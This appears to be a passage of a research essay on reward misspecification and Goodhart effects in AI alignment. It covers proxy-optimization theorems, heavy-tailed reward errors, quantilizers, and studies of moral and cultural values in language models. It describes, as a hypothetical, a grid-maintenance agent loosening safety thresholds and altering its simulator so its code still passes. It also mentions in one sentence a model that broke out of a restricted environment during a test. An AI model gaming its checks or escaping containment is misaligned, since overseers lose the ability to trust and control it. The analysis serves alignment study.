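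Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are the easiest to measure. To add numbers to their example, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3, the other two start at 6, and no attribute can go below zero. Total value is then 18. As the system moves attention toward its proxy, total value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

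The German forests followed a similar course, with timber in the proxy and fodder, bark and forest litter left out.

Two changes to the setup can help. The proxy can refer to the whole state of the world, for example by penalizing large side effects, or the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals after seeing how the machine has divided the resource. Developers do something like the second when they collect new comparisons on an improved model and refit the reward model.

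A defender of learned values would reject the premise that the proxy ignores some attributes, because a reward model is not given a list of attributes. It takes the whole answer as input, and its score can depend on anything in the text that affected the raters' choices. This is a good reply for attributes that are in the text. But the text does not contain an answer's effect on the user a month later, or on someone who never sees the conversation, and a reward model can account for those effects only by predicting them. The proxy may therefore still omit them.

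### Every attribute in the wrong proportion

The philosophical dispute over this theorem has moved to proxies that respond to every attribute people care about. Neth argued in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too narrow a class of proxies, because a proxy can be simpler than true value and still respond to every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection and tests it. The paper considers proxies that rise with every attribute, as true value does, but may trade one attribute against another at different rates than true value does.

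The advantage of a proxy that responds to every attribute is that optimizing it leads to a state where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Economists call the set of these states the Pareto frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, true value cannot fall below its level at the worst point on the frontier. But for any point on the frontier, however little people value it, optimizing some proxy of this kind drives true value down to that level.

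In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals but makes customers less satisfied. A proxy can increase with both meals and satisfaction and still score highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and lets satisfaction fall to nothing.

The size of the loss depends on how wrong the proportions are. In the recommender example, suppose the proxy counts all four attributes but gives revenue double the weight of each of the others. Full optimization then yields a true value of 18.9 out of a possible 20. If revenue gets 100 times the weight, the true value is about 10.3. A defender can accept the theorem and say that a reward learned from people's judgments will get the proportions roughly right, in which case the loss is modest. Cross and colleagues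 also find that optimization can drive true value to its lowest possible level only if the set of possibilities has an odd shape.

People disagree about how much weight each goal should get. Gans considers a model that training has concentrated on the answers that are best under one set of weights. He proves that users whose weights favor a different answer are worse off than if the developer had kept the varied base model and picked from its answers to suit each user. The theorem assumes the developer can pick perfectly, which no developer can do. But it holds even if the reward model's only mistake is about whose trade-offs apply, which is how the Prussian peasants lost out.

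### One wrong state is enough

Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a machine's values must be if nobody breaks them down into attributes. In their simplest setting, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people value each on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can guarantee that the machine's valuation differs from people's in at most a certain fraction of the states. A valuation counts as catastrophic if unlimited optimization of it, by any method, is certain to bring true value to the lowest level available.

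Under the theorem, if people regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrongly valued state can pass a catastrophic valuation. The machine could give the worst state the top value and value every other state correctly.

The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn and crash. A machine that agrees about the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0 is right about 75% of the settings, yet it will cause the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so the guarantee would have to keep the error rate below 0.1%, and with thirty switches, below about one in a billion.

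People are safer when they regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic valuation then has to be wrong about every one of those states and one more. If 100 of the 1,024 states are perfect, a guarantee of fewer than 101 errors, an error rate of just under 10%, excludes the catastrophic valuations. This is somewhat reassuring if, as Grace thinks, human values cover a region and not a point.

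That protection disappears in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues prove that for any valuation people might have, and any guarantee short of perfection, there is a catastrophic valuation that meets the guarantee. They construct it by adding a spike at the worst state that is higher than every other value but narrow enough to pass the test. The earlier scorer that misjudges one plan in a million is an example of this.

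The theorems prove that such valuations exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They call the spike not particularly natural and expect most natural valuations that meet a strict guarantee to be well aligned. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the valuations that training can produce. The obvious candidate is a distribution that favors simple functions, but the probability it gives to any one function depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Defenders of learned values can therefore accept the theorems but reject the inference that training will probably produce such a valuation.

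Some errors are much more natural than a spike at the worst state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a little credit for reaching a means to the goal. In its example, the goal gives a large reward once, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Waiting at the means gives only a twentieth as much reward, but gives it continually. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward therefore stays at the means and never goes on to the goal. A human rater could easily give this kind of credit, since people praise signs of progress. The example assumes an agent that plans over a long future, and a defender could say that this assumption doesn't hold for a model whose raters judge one answer at a time.

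### How large the rare errors are

Other theorems assume a distribution of errors instead of the worst case. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measure as the goal plus an error. They show that how well the highest-measuring options meet the goal depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each.

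Large errors quickly become rare as their size increases if errors follow a bell curve. A value more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 740 draws, and a value more than six above occurs about once in a billion. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed number, such as eight, so enormous errors still occur from time to time.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring options shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the measure remains useful as long as one selects no more strictly than the top e^(−1/(2ε²)) of options, where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. For a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99, that limit is roughly the best option in 50 billion.

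When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the same correlation of 0.99 is much less reassuring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that choosing more strictly than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Among the very highest scores, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated, because an option with an extremely high score most likely has an extremely large error.

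If the error is unrelated to the goal, options chosen for their errors are about average on the goal, so hard optimization loses its early gains and true value ends near where it started. True value falls below the starting point only if large errors tend to occur in bad options, as in Gans's example, where the worst answer has the most inflated score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its thickest tail where true value is lowest, which makes expected true value fall without limit.

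Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the error and the goal more generally. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, dependence does little harm and the goal keeps rising with the measure. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur where the goal is low, and optimizing the measure drives the goal toward zero, its minimum. In earlier results, which assumed that the error is independent of the goal, thicker tails did more damage, but in this example the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner. So a developer would have to know where the errors occur as well as how large they get.

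The tails also affect how well the KL penalty works. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues found in 2024 that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. In an invented example, the reference model's chance of giving an answer that scores above r is 1/r³, so its chance of scoring above a million is one in 10^18. A policy that gives such an answer once in every 10,000 replies, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average score by 100 with a KL divergence of about 0.003. If the chance of a high score fell off as e^(−r) instead, the same gain would require more than 90 units of KL divergence, and the penalty would discourage it.

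A defender of learned rewards would deny that their errors are heavy-tailed. This is one of the few assumptions in the subject that people can check by measurement, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. A developer can also confine scores to a fixed range, which rules out the result that Kwa and colleagues proved. That would not make a reward model safe, since Gans's example is a failure in which no score is above 0.64.

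### How much a designer would have to say

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the problem in bits of information. In its model, a designer gives a machine a reward function that scores outcomes. The machine then learns how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary reward rearranges the world into whatever that reward favours, and almost certainly into something worthless. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. The danger therefore comes from competence, and the question is how much information about the designer's real preferences the reward function must contain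 to avoid it. Their answer is a lower bound:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here V is the safety threshold, v is roughly the true value that results from optimizing an arbitrary reward, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that come up heads with chances V and v. D grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. But that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer needs a list of alternatives. The factor 1/p is roughly the length of that list, where p is the chance that a fully informed machine could bring about the most attainable outcome.

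Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. A single outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, the list might need millions or billions of entries. An agent rewarded for few outages and good results in simulation could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can forbid this once someone has thought of it, but there are too many such failures to think of in advance.

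The bound covers what the paper calls consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the machine produced them, but not objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as a score for imitating what people do. Searching for an extreme result would not raise an imitator's score, because that score does not depend on the results of its actions. Pretraining also falls outside the bound, since it scores a model on predicting the next token and not on what happens afterwards. Refusals of the kind Carlsmith wants fall outside it too. RLHF is harder to classify because a rater who reads one answer is judging something close to an action, while a reward for the results of a long task falls under the bound even if it is learned from human choices. Marklund and colleagues explicitly include such rewards.

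A drawback of imitation is that someone must be able to demonstrate the task. A designer who does not know how to cure cancer can reward a machine for curing it, but cannot show the machine how. Marklund and colleagues say that the great promise of superintelligence is doing things that people do not know how to do, and that this relies on outcome-based objectives.

### Whether a corpus could supply the information

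Preference data alone could not meet a bound this large. If each of the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT had ordered six answers, together they would have contained at most about 39 kilobytes of information. So any detailed knowledge of human values in a reward model must come mainly from pretraining.

A corpus would not be enough either, by the paper's figures. A million terabytes is ten thousand times the size of an illustrative 100-terabyte corpus, and most of a corpus is about things other than what people value.

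But those figures depend on the theorem's assumption that the designer's reward for each outcome is independent of the reward for every other. Under that assumption, learning that someone does not want to burn to death on Monday would tell us nothing about whether they want to on Tuesday. Defenders of learned objectives have good reason to reject the assumption, because the optimistic case for pretraining is that values have patterns a model can learn from examples.

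A perfect copy of the designer's values would be a safe reward function, and it would contain no more information than the values themselves. So if the bound is a million terabytes, its assumptions must imply that human values contain at least that much information. Samin, who is not an optimist, guessed that describing them would take less than a gigabyte. If his guess is even roughly right, the independence assumption is badly wrong for humans.

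Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into independent groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. They argue that the list of alternatives would still be enormous, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. They support this with the special case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

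That seems too strong. A group such as "the grid runs normally and nobody tampers with it" contains an immense number of possible records, and a competent operator can nearly always reach one of them. This greatly lowers the bound. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimizing an arbitrary reward yields one millionth, D is about 9 bits. The bound is then about 9 million bits if the most attainable group can be reached one time in a million, but only 18 bits if it can be reached half the time. The larger figure is roughly a megabyte, the length of a long novel. Both figures are minimums and do not show that so little information would be enough, but a corpus would easily exceed either one.

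Pretraining also conflicts with another of the theorem's assumptions. Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer settles the reward before the machine learns anything about the world, so that, given the designer's values, the reward carries no further information about which outcomes are attainable. But a language model that judges outcomes has learned about the world and people's reactions to it from the same human writing. Marklund and colleagues propose two remedies, one of which is to keep learning what people want while acting, but they leave the theory of that case to future work.

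None of this makes a learned reward safe. A bound in bits doesn't account for computation, so a short description of what people would want after long reflection is of little use to a training run that can't carry out that reflection. The information also has to affect the score. A pretrained model may contain a lot of information about human values that the reward model built on it never uses.

### Limiting the search

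The paper's other remedy is to limit how strongly the proxy is optimized. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some reward function, optimized to a limited degree, will do better than acting at random, provided the best uninformed plans are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' law. The three-answer model behaves this way, with its best results near b = 30. The theorem does not specify the right degree of optimization, and finding it requires some information about true value that is independent of the proxy.

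It is also unclear how much optimization a deployed language model does. Developers usually stop training early and freeze the model, after which it does not explicitly maximize anything. Marklund and colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which such frozen systems are safe. Defenders of learned values can fairly say that a theorem about perfect maximizers does not yet apply to these models.

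Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues mention as a promising design, limit the search directly. A quantilizer takes the actions that a base distribution would produce, ranks them by proxy score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%.

This definition guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm of any kind can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution would cause a disaster, at most one in 10,000 will do so under a quantilizer with q = 1%. This bound holds even if the proxy gives disasters its highest scores. In the three-answer example, picking from the top half gives a mean acceptability of 0.88, slightly better than the best result with the KL penalty, but picking from the top 2% gives 0.40.

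The guarantee holds for any proxy, but only if the base is safe. This fits the case for learned values fairly well, since a model that imitates people would seldom do anything that people almost never do. A critic can answer that the corpus contains plenty of cruelty and fraud, and that imitation offers little guidance in situations no person has faced. The bound also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If a system makes ten successive choices and quantilizes each at 10%, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base. Quantilizing once, over whole plans, keeps the factor at ten but limits the system to plans that could be drawn from the base.

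## Tests of the values that pretraining leaves in a model

Quantilizers and learned reward models both depend on what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers can measure part of this by comparing models' answers to moral cases and survey questions with people's answers. The results are evidence of how well a model captures the judgments people have recorded in text, and of whose judgments those are.

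### Moral labels without human labels

A base model may give a wrong answer because of a poor prompt rather than missing knowledge. To get around this, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole set of cases from the model's own predictions.

Each case ends in a claim, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and the label marks the claim as true or false. ICM gives a few cases random labels, then repeatedly adds a label or changes one, and scores the whole set after each step:

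score = w × Σ log P(label i | case i and all other labelled cases) − penalty for contradictions

Here w sets the weight of the first term, which measures how well the model predicts each label from the rest. Suppose that, given the other labelled cases, the model assigns "true" a probability of 90% for a new case. Labelling that case true adds −0.11 to the sum, and labelling it false adds −2.30. The second term penalizes labels that contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B and B above A. ICM keeps any change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower it, so that the search doesn't settle too early on a poor labelling.

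Avoiding contradictions would not be enough, because labels that track something irrelevant, such as the length of a case, can also be consistent. The first term favours labels that follow a pattern the model already predicts easily. ICM therefore seems to work only when the pattern researchers want is prominent in the model, so its success on moral cases is evidence that moral judgment is prominent there.

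Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on four base models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They first used 2,024 cases from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowd judgments on everyday conduct. The human labels were withheld from ICM and used only to score its results. ICM's labels matched them at least 81% of the time on every model. With an ordinary prompt, the smaller Llama did barely better than chance and the larger one reached about 75%. The chat versions, which developers had trained further to answer users, did better than the prompted base models but worse than ICM. Fine-tuning the base models on their own ICM labels raised accuracy slightly, to about the level achieved by fine-tuning on human labels.

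The results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark that sorts moral questions by type. Accuracy improved most on commonsense cases, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. ICM raised it from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On questions about duties and fairness, the smaller Llama's accuracy rose from about 58% to 80%.

Utilitarian items, which ask for the more pleasant of two experiences, improved least. The smaller Llama went from 52% to 60%, Mistral from 49% to 60%, and the larger Llama from 76% to 82%. In one item, a game of hide and seek either makes a little brother giggle or tires him out enough to nap without whining. People could reasonably disagree about which is more pleasant, so the items themselves may partly explain the low scores. But a system that ranks outcomes has to make such comparisons constantly, and two of the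 models were not far above guessing.

The third test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models made errors on 11.97% of them on average, the chat models on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. All the models did better with "should have the right" than with "have the right".

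That last result points to a problem with the test. A model counts as biased if it denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country. But "false" is also a fair description of how they live, even if they have the right and their government violates it. The correct answer to each statement is also the same for every group. ICM rewards labels that are easy to predict from one another, so it may cut errors partly by making the answers uniform.

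Alizadeh and colleagues also fitted a reward model to labels that started from ICM. Its accuracy on new Norm Bank cases was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model fitted to human labels. They then trained a policy against each reward model. The policy trained without human labels won 71.7% of direct comparisons, though they don't say in the main text who or what judged the comparisons.

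### What agreement with the labels measures

The benchmarks are public, so their cases and verdicts may have been in the models' pretraining data. ETHICS dates from 2021 and took its longer commonsense cases from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues do not report checking whether the pretraining data included the test cases. Norm Bank is not an independent confirmation, since it includes items from ETHICS. Memory alone would not easily explain why the smaller Llama did so badly with an ordinary prompt, but ICM could be bringing out remembered verdicts along with general moral judgment. Testing the models on cases written after their training would separate memory from judgment.

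The labels also come from a narrow group. The short ETHICS cases came from English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the benchmark includes only cases on which raters largely agreed, with thresholds such as four out of five. A score of 96% therefore means agreement with North American and British raters on questions they found easy, which is evidence that the model has learned their conventions.

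Conventions are enough to rule out killing patients to cure cancer. But in the Prussian forests, the question was how much timber revenue could justify taking away people's grazing. Raters would probably have disagreed, and a benchmark that requires consensus would have dropped the question.

The main limitation is that the test only measures how a model labels actions. A model can correctly label quitting without notice as impolite, but the test does not put it in a situation where it has to act. Fine-tuning on moral labels makes the model a better classifier, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether the model acts on those labels when they conflict with a task.

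### Whose judgments the text carries

An early test of GPT-3, a base model, suggested that its training text had an American slant. In 2021, before OpenAI opened the model to the public, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked it to summarize texts whose values often differed from those common in the United States (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). About 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English.

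One text was an Australian firearms law that treats gun ownership as a privilege subject to public safety. Four of six summaries kept that idea reasonably well. One became a warning that the government would confiscate all firearms and a call for Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. Another text was a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks the man who wants a woman to resist him just enough to make winning worthwhile. Six of nine summaries changed its meaning, and one became dating advice about why women find nice men boring. Of twenty summaries of a speech in which Angela Merkel based the treatment of refugees on Germany's constitution, ten departed from her position, including one that supported limiting immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because those documents are written to satisfy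 many countries.

Johnson and colleagues call these examples illustrative, not representative. GPT-3 was also a weak summarizer by later standards, and because the study chose texts for their distance from American opinion, it can't show how often the model would have garbled an American one. But two of the drifted summaries, on guns and on dating, sound like American arguments rather than random errors. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the original model no longer exists. Still, unlike moral labelling, it tested whether a model would keep the values in a text it was given, and GPT-3 sometimes replaced them with more familiar ones.

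Larger comparisons use the World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries about religion, family, work, politics and trust. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu that compared seven models' answers with survey answers from 64 countries. The models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Asking in a country's own language improved the match somewhat. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person", with no country named, give answers that place them among the countries of Catholic Europe.

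Czolgowski and Iyasele tested how well an American, a Polish and a Chinese model represented the opinions of 63 types of people from the three countries, and none of the models did best on its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its largest error on the Chinese population, at 0.436 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, though its size may have contributed, since it was by far the smallest of the three. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the five types of people it represented worst. The Polish model's error on those types fell by 16.8%, but its worst errors moved from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. Adding data for the people a model represents badly can therefore shift the harm to other people, much as Soviet planners found when they added indicators.

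Part of the mismatch comes from how people ask the question. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 101 survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country. They asked each model to answer as a person from the country, and separately to predict how such a person would answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers in English were on average 0.34 away from the country's answers. Playing the role reduced the distance to 0.31, and predicting reduced it to 0.27. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also did better at predicting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well at both. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained hard.

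A distance of 0.27 is better than it sounds, because the model gave one answer per question and a single answer can't match a divided population. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, answering yes still leaves a distance of 0.38. The experiment does show that models contain information about other countries that their default answers don't use. That information is useful to someone who asks a model what people in Jordan want, but it does little for a Jordanian who asks a chatbot a question and gets its default answer.

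### How much of the range is left

Averages can hide a loss of variety within a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models guess the answers of real survey respondents from twelve countries, based on short descriptions that included details such as age, religion and trust in strangers. Ziaei measured accuracy and also the ratio of the variation in the guesses to the variation in real answers to the same question in the same country. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means they all answer alike.

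The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22, so its answers varied somewhat more than people's. After training on example answers, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy on individual people rose by less than one percentage point. The ratio was still 0.60 after preference training and training with verifiable rewards. In this training sequence, at least, the variation fell before any reward model was involved.

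Some of the base model's extra variety could be error. It guessed correctly 50.3% of the time, while always giving each question's most common answer would have been correct 52.6% of the time. None of the eleven models that Ziaei tested without survey training clearly beat that rule. But the base model's overall distribution of answers was closer to the real distribution than any other model's, which random noise would not produce.

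The figures showing less variety also need care, because Ziaei mostly recorded only each model's most probable answer. Even an ideal forecaster would understate how much people differ if it always gave the most likely answer. To test whether this explained the lost variety, Ziaei had two models trained on survey data sample from their full range of probabilities, but their answers were hardly more varied. The more accurate model changed only 3.7% of its answers, which implies an average confidence of about 96% in guesses that were right 58% of the time. Its simulated answers for Nigerians had 11% of the real variation, compared with 70% to 87% for Western, rich and democratic countries.

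Later training doesn't move every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how strongly models favor a culture's norms over an individual's preferences. Instruction tuning shifted Llama toward the individual's preferences, and Mistral and DeepSeek toward the norms. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite work by Rozado in which chat models leaned left on political tests while their base versions were comparatively neutral. A base model that answers such tests erratically would also look neutral, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Ziaei's about where a model's opinions come from.

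The most publicized claim about lost variety is that models have become a hive mind. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked models open-ended questions and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Repeated answers from one model were very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the questions. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

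Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. It is unknown how much of that sameness is peculiar to models, because nobody had collected human answers to the same questions. The two groups of metaphors also failed to reappear in a new set of 750, where 80.5% compared time to a river and the rest were scattered over many images.

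*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem of measuring similarity because it asks for one-word answers. It gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as naming a tree, a tool or a virtue, up to eight times each. On 28 of the prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. For trees, 95% of the answers were oak. Twenty of the categories also appear in an older study that recorded what American students said first. In those categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Second-choice answers had the largest drop in share from students to models. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

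The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could and all came from one country around 2004. It also concerns vocabulary rather than morals. But Parikh's data help explain where the narrowing comes from. If models had drawn from the answers in proportion to how common each word is in text, the leading answer would have made up 12% of the replies on average, instead of the actual 63%. Copying word frequencies from a corpus would therefore have left far more variety.

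Parikh also examined open models at several points in their training. The base models already ranked the favourite first among the leading answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Training on example answers did not increase that percentage. In the largest model, it did make the favourite more probable, and the share of replies matching the favourite rose from 23% to 54%, though part of that rise came from the model learning to answer at all.

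*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. A base Llama asked to complete a metaphor about time compared it to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with a cheerful chatbot-style phrase, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the sandwich metaphor, and river remained the most common answer at 48%. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. The researchers tested only five topics, and commercial training uses far more data.

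These experiments support much of the Cosmos Institute's claim that later training selects from what is already in the model. They also suggest that it selects whatever was most common. If this is as true of moral concerns as it is of fruit, a concern that one person in seven would raise first could almost vanish from the finished model's answers but remain easy to find in the base model. None of these studies tested that directly, though Ziaei's survey results come close.

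### What people do not write down

The comparisons so far take the text as given, but much of what people know is never written down. James C. Scott thinks that planners fail largely because they ignore this tacit knowledge, which he calls metis. One of his examples is the harbour pilot who takes over from a ship's captain near port. The captain may be the better sailor on the open sea, but the pilot knows that harbour's currents and shoals. In another example, Squanto, a Native American, is said to have told settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This rule delays planting when spring is late, whereas a fixed date from an almanac would be too early. Scott claims that such knowledge is local, comes from practice, and loses much of its use when turned into general rules.

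This objection is only partly right about language models. Squanto's rule is in many books, so a model can repeat it, and models can also learn from repair forums, farming diaries and nurses' complaints about hospital software. A corpus contains far more practical advice than the foresters' tables did. But it still leaves some knowledge out. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, can't be fully put into words. Some facts seem too obvious to local people to mention. And people may avoid recording the informal habits that keep an organization going, because those habits break its rules. Scott points out that workers can bring a factory nearly to a halt by following the written rules exactly.

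A model with good values can still cause harm if it lacks practical knowledge. It might give full weight to a village's need for grazing and still not know which clearing the cattle depend on in a dry year. The forester's table also lacked this kind of knowledge, but a model can ask the villagers, if someone lets it and they have a reason to answer. Multiple-choice surveys can't show how much of this knowledge a model lacks. A better test would compare a model's advice with that of experienced local people on decisions whose results are already known.

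Many people also leave little text of any kind. Johnson and colleagues cite figures from around 2020 of 98% internet use in Northern Europe and about 29% in Africa, and add that literacy, money, disability and secure housing all affect who contributes to the web. China had 854 million internet users, more than any other country, yet GPT-3's training data contained 190 million Chinese words against 181 billion English ones. The developers' choice of sources must account for much of that difference. Recent corpora may well be more balanced, but more data from the web would still miss people who don't write there. Surveys reach some of them, which is one reason the poor results for countries such as Libya and Bangladesh matter.

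Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that, because large models depend on recorded text, they are a new way for people to use what others have recorded, like print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, rather than intelligent agents. A price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a government statistic summarizes the lives of a population. Both are useful but lose information. In their account, a language model summarizes text and pictures in the same way.

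This gives the optimists a lot of support. Farrell and colleagues accept that models contain a surprising amount of information about human culture and pick up subtle patterns in it. They suggest that developers could bring different perspectives into contact, for example by having models with different outlooks debate each other. Such debates would provide much richer guidance than a production target.

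But the argument also groups language models with the indicators that failed. Farrell and colleagues recall that before 2008 central banks guided policy by a few key variables and paid little attention to the instability building up in housing. They say that models are designed to be accurate on average, so they tend to be most accurate about what is common in their data and least accurate about what is rare. A richer summary leaves out less, but it still leaves out more of some people's lives than of others'. Ziaei's result for Nigeria is what one would expect from their argument.

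Farrell and colleagues' denial that models are agents is less convincing. If they were right, it would be pointless to ask what a trained model pursues, and the only objectives to worry about would be those of its owners and users. Their view fits a base model completing metaphors quite well, but it is a poor description of the Mythos model that broke out of a restricted environment during a test, whatever was happening inside it. They allow that future systems might be more like agents, and their point about lossy summaries doesn't depend on whether models are agents.

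They also observe that earlier technologies of this kind became tolerable with the help of other institutions. Editors and libel laws helped with print, and deposit insurance helped with banking. People had to campaign for these institutions. A carbon tax can make prices reflect a harm they would otherwise leave out, but only if a government imposes one.

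## What preference data and reward models measure

A base model contains a great deal of information about what people value, but later training acts only on what is reflected in a score. Whether a reward model is a narrow indicator depends on what people's choices between answers record and what the reward model adds when it turns those choices into scores.

### One comparison, from rater to score

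Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about paying for college. One is warm and fluent, and the other is stiffer but lists the right grants. The rater skims both and picks the warm one. The developer has the prompt, the two answers and a record of which one the rater chose. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) list what such a record omits: why the rater chose that answer, how strongly they preferred it, whether their reason was a good one, whether the choice reflects personal taste or a view of the public good, and anything they wanted that neither answer offered.

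The Bradley-Terry formula sets the gap between two answers' scores by the share of raters who picked each one. The same share produces the same gap whether the raters found the answers nearly equal or thought the losing one dangerous.

Individual ratings are also unreliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's ratings of written and spoken answers and found an intraclass correlation of 0.241 for text. This means that roughly a quarter of the variation in single ratings came from differences between the answers, and the rest from differences between raters and from chance. Achieving moderate reliability would triple the cost of collecting ratings, and achieving good reliability would multiply it by nine. The standard formula for averaging raters gives similar results. Using three raters per answer raises the correlation to about 0.49, and using nine raises it to about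 0.74.

Averaging ratings does not correct errors that most raters miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 conversations between people and chatbots, allowing up to 30 minutes per claim, far longer than a rater could spend. Twelve of the conversations contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, while another dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people who differ in what they know can produce the same kind of data point. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, also warns that faster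 answers may seem more reliable regardless of their content.

### When raters disagree for good reasons

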